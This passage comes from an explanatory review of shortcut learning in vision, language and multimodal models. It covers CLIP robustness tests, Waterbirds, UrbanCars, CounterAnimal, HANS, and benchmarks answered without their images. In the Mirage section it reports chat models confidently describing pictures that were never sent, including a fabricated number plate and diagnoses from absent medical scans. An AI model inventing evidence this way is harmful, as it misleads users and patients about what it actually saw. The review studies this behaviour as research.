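The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task, so any shortcut it takes when used this way must come from pretraining. A user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a camel", and CLIP picks the caption whose internal representation is most similar to the picture's.

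By 2021 researchers had made several harder versions of the ImageNet test. According to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet gets 77% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, but only 40% of artistic renderings and 28% of sketches. CLIP did far better on such tests than earlier models. This might have been because its web training data contained very similar pictures, so the 2023 study removed the training pictures that resembled a test set more closely than ImageNet's own training pictures do. A small CLIP model's accuracy fell by a relative 11% on sketches, 6% on renderings, and less on the other tests. Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage, although many other sketches may have stayed in the data.

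These tests mostly change the style of a picture and do not show which cue a model uses. Broad pretraining also helped on some practical tasks. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that, with the same network design, CLIP's pretraining beat ImageNet's on three of six datasets, including one of wildlife-camera photographs.

Accuracy on shifted data also tends to rise with accuracy on familiar data. John Miller and colleagues called this "accuracy on the line" in 2021, because models plotted by the two scores fall close to a straight line. Larger models and datasets reliably raise accuracy on familiar data, so under this pattern they should raise accuracy on shifted data too. The pattern can't hold for every shift, though, as we saw with the grass rule for cows and camels.

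A model can also do better on shifted data than the line predicts, which researchers call effective robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured it for 89 models by comparing images where a class's spurious cues are strongest with images where they are weakest. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after the researchers fitted a new last layer to it with ImageNet labels, so part of its advantage came from never having been fitted to ImageNet. The same classes tended to have large gaps between the two sets of images across models (average correlation 0.69), which suggests that the data largely determine which shortcuts are available.

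### More pretraining data, and the exceptions it still needs

The clearest evidence that broad pretraining helps comes from Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* They fine-tuned twelve networks on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. Half had been pretrained on the standard ImageNet (1.3 million images) and half on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The table gives their worst-group accuracy.

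| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers, three times as wide | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

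Pretraining on the larger dataset substantially improved every network's results. Larger networks did better only with that dataset (right-hand column). With ImageNet pretraining alone, the widest convolutional network did worse than the smallest. The transformers in the two columns also differed in data augmentation, so the convolutional networks give a better comparison of the datasets.

Ghosal and colleagues then pasted each bird onto both water and land. Of the birds each model had classified correctly, the base transformer with broad pretraining still classified 93.9% correctly after the background changed, compared with 71.9% for the version pretrained only on ImageNet.

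Ghosal and colleagues argue that broad pretraining helps a network learn from the exceptions in the fine-tuning data. When they removed 90% of the training pictures of waterbirds on land, the smallest convolutional network's accuracy on its worst group fell nearly to chance. The small transformer's accuracy also fell, but more slowly. Pretraining therefore helped networks learn more from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples.

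Zero-shot tests evaluate models without fine-tuning. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds images, and CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of waterbirds on land. CLIP had not been trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the link between waterbirds and water from web data. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same as that of an ordinary network trained directly on the planted correlation.

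Model size seems to help here. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP models could tell real pictures of a class from pictures that contained only a misleading cue. The cues included 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling the pictures apart.

### 194 image-text models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) examines whether size reliably reduces shortcut learning across 194 public image-text models, from the original CLIP to 2025 families such as SigLIP 2 and MobileCLIP2. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their training sets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion images.

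All the tests were zero-shot. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two bias tests, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, gender is the misleading cue for hair colour. In UrbanCars, the background and an extra object can both mislead. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
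|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but model size did not predict performance on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicted it poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracy between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars group.

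Large models often differ from small ones in training data and image resolution as well as size, so Sarridis and colleagues picked out 11 sets in which the models differed only in size. They compared each model with every larger one in its set, making 26 pairs. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group.

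The matched comparisons suggest that size had no dependable effect on UrbanCars, so the 4.2-point average loss is not good evidence that size does harm. The larger model won 12 of the comparisons and lost 13, often by wide margins. One set of four CLIP models, from smallest to largest, scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The average loss also comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The nine comparisons involving these models average a loss of about 15 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5.

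### Prompts, and a lean towards one answer

Zero-shot scores depend on how the captions are worded. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the bias tests with 80 caption templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, but they mark a correlation of 0.19 as statistically significant for image resolution, so calling model size "irrelevant" slightly overstates the result.

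Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars can also be low for reasons other than shortcuts. The dataset has only two classes, and a model whose captions happen to favour "urban" will misclassify many country cars on any background. A score of 31.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, could come from this bias, from the misleading cues, or from both.

Results for the separate groups of pictures make it less likely that a lean is the full explanation. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the extra object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the extra object did, and 0.16 when both did. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps them when the context is right. The correlation between training data size and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 across all the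 groups.

The study is also limited to two bias tests, one of them made by pasting pictures together, and to models of at most 3.6 billion parameters. Some models still did well. The best on UrbanCars, a SigLIP model, reached 86.4% on the worst group with no training on the task, whereas ordinary training on UrbanCars gives about 20%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since only ordinary training exposes a network to the planted correlation, but avoiding that exposure is a practical benefit of broad pretraining.

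### How much of it is the data?

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that training data matter more than size, and that careful data selection matters a great deal. Their main example is a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between models trained on DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B, two datasets of about two billion images each. They attribute the gap to "curation alone", but the averages below, from the same study, make that hard to accept.

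| Training data | Selection | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million | unfiltered | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million | unfiltered | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool, 1 billion | unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion | unfiltered | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp, 1 billion | filtered from CommonPool | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl, 2.5 billion | unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
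| DFNDR, 2 billion | curated | 78.0% | 78.7% |

Each row averages over different models, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the data. DFNDR-2B comes from the project that built MobileCLIP2, a model family with its own training method, which could account for some of the gap. On CelebA, the same two datasets give nearly equal results.

Comparing the one-billion-picture DataComp and CommonPool datasets comes closest to a direct test of filtering, because DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool. Filtering is associated with a 28-point advantage on CelebA but none on UrbanCars. The benefit of more data is also uneven. Across the four CommonPool rows, the UrbanCars score triples as the dataset grows to a billion pictures, then stops rising, so the smallest datasets may account for much of the overall correlation with data size.

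### Animals on snow and on grass

Unlike UrbanCars, which is artificial, the CounterAnimal test uses real photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a small CLIP model on the pictures. For each kind of animal, they kept the two backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, provided the difference was more than five percentage points. The test contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

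They then tested other CLIP models and networks trained only on ImageNet.

| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
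| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

The second and third rows have the same network design and almost the same accuracy on the easier backgrounds, but the CLIP model's accuracy drops further on the harder ones. The researchers wrote on the project page, under the earlier title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, that ImageNet models "are more robust than CLIPs".

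Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds in a way that favours the ImageNet networks over CLIP. Any model does badly on pictures selected for its own mistakes, and models with similar training tend to share those mistakes. The ImageNet networks were not used in the selection. They had also trained on exactly the list of classes in the test, which gave them a further advantage. Wang and colleagues intended the bias in the selection, and they point out that researchers had designed the older tests, on which CLIP looked so robust, around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Both kinds of test favour models that were not used to select the pictures, so neither can settle which kind of model is more robust in general. The later version of the paper limits the claim to the cues that CounterAnimal captures.

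This problem affects comparisons among CLIP models less, particularly because Wang and colleagues excluded the network design and the training data of the model they had used for selection. Among models trained on LAION's two billion pairs, the drop was 20.0 points for the smallest and 10.6 for the largest. Increasing the data from 400 million pairs to two billion reduced the drop by less than two points in each of two designs.

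Model size helped here and extra data hardly did. This conflicts only partly with the results of Sarridis and colleagues, who seemed to find the reverse. Their averages for LAION's 400 million and two billion pairs are also similar on UrbanCars (60.3% and 62.2%), and the largest of their four CLIP models trained on LAION did better than the smallest. The two studies still disagree about whether size helps in general, and their tests differ in too many ways to say why.

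### Is the background really to blame?

A polar bear on grass may also be further away, partly hidden or in an odd pose. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue that such differences explain most of the errors on CounterAnimal. They hid one region of a picture at a time from a CLIP model to measure how much each region contributed to its answer, then checked whether the important regions lay on the animal or the background.

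The model misclassified 32.1% of the easier pictures and 46.6% of the harder ones. By this measure, the background caused only 6.2% of the errors in the easier set and 7.3% in the harder set. Those errors amount to about 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in each set, so they would explain less than a tenth of the gap in error rates. Far more errors came from confusing similar animals, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah.

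That probably understates the role of the background. The method assigns each error to either the animal or the background, but a model can use mainly the animal to recognize a spotted cat and then use the background to determine which kind. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) ran a more direct test by removing the background with masks. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps stayed almost unchanged, at about 10 and 6 points, so something other than the background must cause most of the drop, at least in those models.

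Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, using an image generator to place 33 kinds of object in 20 settings each. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on average, and the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the average drop may be due to how strange the generated pictures look. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but among three sizes trained on LAION's two billion image-text pairs, background-driven errors stayed at roughly 7% of all pictures. Every model relied more on the background when the object was smaller.

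### A cue that people can't see

Cameras and image compression leave invisible traces in pictures. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that these traces affect which pictures a model represents as similar. Much the same group investigated the cause in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026).

The new study measures separately whether a model encodes a trace and whether the trace affects its answers. To test encoding, the researchers train a simple classifier to predict the compression setting or camera from the model's internal features. To test the effect on answers, they classify a picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one condition, only pictures of the right class share the test picture's compression setting, and in the other, pictures of the wrong classes share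 it. A model unaffected by compression will be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy shows how much compression affects its answers.

To find the source of the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 settings and varied how consistently they paired each class with one setting. When the pairing was more consistent, the trained network encoded compression better, and compression interfered more with its predictions. When the settings were random, the network's features contained almost no information about them.

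The early layers of every network examined encoded the traces. The information faded in the deeper layers of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but grew stronger in one trained with a strong correlation between the traces and the labels. A classifier that can identify the camera from an early layer therefore doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on it.

The same thing happens when the links between camera and subject are not planted. In a web collection of about 40 million pictures with camera data, pictures captioned as football have longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots. The researchers trained CLIP-style networks on three subsets, in which such links were strengthened, left at their natural strength or weakened. Stronger links made the camera more distracting. The results for encoding were less clear, which is another reason to measure encoding and distraction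 separately.

Broader pretraining made this shortcut worse. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k encoded more of the traces than networks pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, and their predictions were more affected by them. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k had, however, helped a lot on Waterbirds. Compression settings and classes are more closely linked in ImageNet-21k than in ImageNet, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the planted experiment.

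The effect is modest in ordinary training. A network trained on computer-generated versions of the ImageNet classes showed a distraction of 2 points for compression and 6 for resizing, which Stojnić and colleagues describe as comparable to the results of training on the real pictures. Their measure also counts every part of the representation, including parts that a trained last layer might not use.

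Blurring pictures, changing their colours and removing colour during training considerably reduced the sensitivity, as did adding one layer to a finished model and training it to hide the compression setting. Hiding the setting also made models less sensitive to resizing and to the camera used, whereas on UrbanCars suppressing one cue could increase reliance on another. For the most sensitive models, including CLIP, the added layer often raised accuracy on sketches and renderings too.

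### Chat models that accept images

Chat models can be asked anything about a picture, so there is no fixed set of labels for a cue to correlate with. To find shortcuts, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 11,225 questions from existing tests that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 in which a misleading cue seemed to have caused the error, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking.

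For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. They tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. The accuracy of eight of them is shown below.

| Model | Real pictures with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
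|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

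Every model did worse than guessing on the real pictures, but these were all pictures that GPT-4o had already got wrong. Its own score was therefore bound to be low, and similar models probably share many of its mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but they still don't isolate the effect of the cue, because the ordinary questions are different and may be easier. A proper comparison would use the same questions without the cue. The researchers had pictures without the cue, but they used them to select questions and didn't report every model's score on them. With only ten pictures on each side, luck alone will sometimes produce a 30-point difference.

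Some of the 124 patterns may also not be shortcuts. A model can mistake a mannequin for a person because the two look alike, without relying on any correlation in the training data. Nobody has checked the training data for the other patterns either. The ski poles and similar cases do look like shortcuts, though, and they show that broad training had not removed shortcuts from that generation of models. Larger size didn't clearly protect against them, since the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on both kinds of misleading picture.

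Warning the models helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to look out for misleading features and describe them before answering, its accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the real pictures and from 43% to 58% on the generated ones. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect but also greater drawbacks. The researchers trained two small open models on generated pictures from some of the patterns and tested them on patterns not used in training.

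| Model and training | Real pictures, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, no fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, no fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% |

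Yang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and the losses as a sign that the models' ordinary performance had relied on shortcuts. Another explanation fits the results equally well. In the fine-tuning pictures, the answer suggested by the most striking thing in view is always wrong, so a model could learn a new shortcut, which is to reject the obvious answer. This would work on unseen misleading pictures and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary pictures recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

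The leading chat models of late 2026 are several generations newer, so these scores don't apply to them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) provides some evidence on newer small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. One of its methods is to ask a model whether an object is in a picture, edit the object out, and ask again. A "yes" to the edited picture suggests that the model is answering from the surroundings, although an imperfect edit can leave traces of the object. After training to unlearn such answers, the models consistently reported fewer objects that weren't there. Small open models of that generation therefore still made errors of this kind, but that is little evidence of how often the largest models make them.

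## Withholding or altering the input: tests of language and multimodal models

Nobody can search the training data of a large chat model for every misleading cue, so researchers often test such models by changing their inputs. Some tests remove the part of the input that the question is about and check whether the model still scores well. Others change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options, and check whether the answer changes.

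Pfungst had to suspect that Clever Hans was watching people before he thought of blocking the horse's view. Removing the intended feature requires no such guess. If a model can answer questions about a picture without the picture, it must have another way to get the answers, even if nobody can name it. The test doesn't show what the model is using instead, or whether it still does so when the picture is there. Changing an irrelevant detail requires a guess about the cue, but it shows directly whether the answer depends on that cue.

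### Judging two sentences from the second one

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, even though the task should be impossible without a premise. Always giving the most common answer would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

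The crowd workers' habits explain this. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that she was not taking money as the contradiction, and that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family as the neutral sentence. Habits like these made negation a sign of contradiction and purpose clauses a sign of neutrality. The example in SNLI's instructions described dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and "outdoors" became one of the strongest signs that a hypothesis followed from its premise.

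To see whether full models used these signs, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that this model relied partly on the signs, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons. But a model using only the signs would have scored far below 72.7% on questions the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so this model must also have used the premise.

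Data written by language models has the same weakness. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly answered 72% of SNLI's test questions and 88% of the questions in a set written by GPT-4.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark on which hypothesis-only models do poorly. In its second round, a network that saw both sentences scored 43.3%, and one that saw only the hypothesis scored 42.6%. The hypothesis-only network reached 98% of the other's score mainly because the network with both sentences could barely do the task. A high ratio can therefore mean that the answers can be guessed from partial input, or just that the model does badly with the full input.

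### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used the other design. They suspected that inference models followed three rules based on shared words, and built a test called HANS from sentences on which each rule fails:

- **Lexical overlap:** a hypothesis follows if all its words are in the premise. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
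- **Subsequence:** any unbroken run of words from the premise follows. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

MultiNLI's training data favored these rules. The overlap rule fitted 2,158 examples and failed on 261. In 133 of those exceptions, only the premise contained a negation, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not".

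HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and in half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then state of the art. All four were nearly always right when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules failed, the models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as a judge calling a lawyer and a lawyer calling a judge.

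Later language models did better, though unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked chat models the same kind of question without training them on the task. The table gives the models' accuracy on pairs where the rule fails.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
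| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) also found that GPT-4 did worse on two of the three rules when the prompt included worked examples.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. The table doesn't support this, since the larger Llama 2 did much better than the smaller one on two rules and about the same on the third. Their results with three examples in the prompt support it better, because the larger Llama 2 answered "follows" to nearly everything and scored below 4% on all three sets.

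Adding trivially true statements such as "and green is not red" to the end of ordinary hypotheses lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. The addition contains a negation but doesn't change the logical relation between premise and hypothesis. On a strict reading, some of the new answers may be defensible, because the premise contains no information about green.

Models with as few as about 3 billion parameters now come close to solving HANS. In November 2026, Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran 300 HANS pairs on seven open "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The five with about 3 billion parameters or more scored 89% to 94%. The two with under a billion scored 74% and 68%, and got only 16 to 21% of the constituent traps right. Delaunay tested no frontier models, but they are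 unlikely to fail where a 3-billion-parameter model passes. However, HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences come from a few templates, so later models may owe part of their scores to having seen the test or similar sentences in training.

### Questions about missing pictures

In the Stanford-led study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the pictures from chat models that accept images. They first sent 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with no picture attached. Every model they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described a picture more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

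Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate for a nonexistent car and reported an acute stroke on a brain scan that nobody had sent. Researchers asked it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the error more understandable, but a failed upload creates a similar situation. Models in ordinary chat applications detected the missing image more often than models accessed through programming interfaces.

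The next experiment linked inventing a picture, which isn't itself shortcut learning, to shortcuts by measuring how often the answers were still right.

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. They define the "mirage score" as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Average mirage scores were between 70% and 80% for the models and ranged from 60% to 99% for the benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

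The ratio makes no allowance for guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists here of 430 yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with the pictures and tossed a coin without them would have a mirage score of 71%. If $a$ is accuracy with images, $b$ accuracy without them and $c$ the accuracy of guessing, a fairer measure is

$$\frac{b - c}{a - c}$$

The study gives enough counts to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. Guessing gives an expected accuracy of 20% on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases), and 25% on the version of MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) used here.

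| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
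| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

These shares are still large for questions that are supposed to need an image. But the paper's own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM contradict its claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them. It may have used the images more, or it may just have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

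The prompts also affected the scores. They required the models to choose exactly one answer on the multiple-choice tests, so the models answered without a picture partly because they were following instructions. The prompts also named the benchmark, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures on both benchmarks where the researchers checked. This suggests that the model had learned something about those benchmarks in training, perhaps including some of the questions.

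### A chest X-ray champion that reads no X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters released before the benchmark, on 100,000 of the public training questions and answers. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every frontier model in the comparison on the held-out test, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

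This experiment repeats the hypothesis-only experiment of 2018, but withholds X-rays instead of premises. It shows that the wording of the questions and options gives away many of the answers, and that a network trained on them will learn to exploit this. The comparison with the radiologists is unfair, because they hadn't studied 100,000 earlier questions by the same writers, as the network had. The experiment also doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same patterns, since the researchers hadn't trained those models on the ReXVQA questions.

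### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without their image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1's accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy with that instruction was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

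They propose that the model works in two ways and picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if a picture were there, but they acknowledge that this mechanism is an inference. The drop fits that account, but the instruction also asked the model to give its reasons, and telling a model that the key evidence is gone might make it answer more cautiously. Whatever the mechanism, a benchmark filtered by asking models to guess will still contain questions they can answer without the picture.

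### Does the model ignore the picture?

A high score without the picture shows that a model can reach the answers some other way, but the model may still use the picture when it has one. Similarly, a doctor may guess pneumonia from a cough and fever and then confirm it on the X-ray. Many of the doctor's diagnoses would be the same without the X-rays, even though the doctor looked at every one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

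The B-Clean filtering method gives better evidence. It runs every model under comparison without the pictures, removes each question that any of them answered correctly, and tests the models on the remaining questions with the pictures restored.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
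| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

Every model had failed every remaining question without its picture, so a model that ignored pictures should do no better than guessing. On MMMU-Pro the models got about 70% of these questions right, so they must have been using the pictures. On MicroVQA they scored at about chance, so there is no sign that the pictures helped with those questions. GPT-5.1's overall MicroVQA score rose by about 18 points when it had the pictures, but most of that gain came on questions that another model had answered correctly without pictures.

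B-Clean deletes more questions than are faulty. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, so lucky guesses could account for much of the loss. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering.

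Filtering changed the models' rankings on two of the three benchmarks. Scores on the full benchmarks could therefore mislead anyone choosing a model for its visual ability.

### Swapping the picture

A direct way to test whether a model uses a picture is to replace it with one that makes a different answer correct. In one test in *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) took 40 questions from a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and replaced each picture with one that matched an option that had been wrong, leaving the question and the options unchanged.

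| Model | Original picture | Swapped picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The test is good evidence that GPT-5 used the pictures. A model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers after the swap. GPT-5's old answers were right on 83.3% of questions, so repeating them would have been right on at most 16.7% after the swap. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it changed its answer to match the new picture on at least 35% of questions. Gu and colleagues interpret the drops as brittle reliance on learned links between pictures and answers. The test is weaker evidence that GPT-5 used the pictures badly, because, as the researchers concede, the new pictures may have been harder to read.

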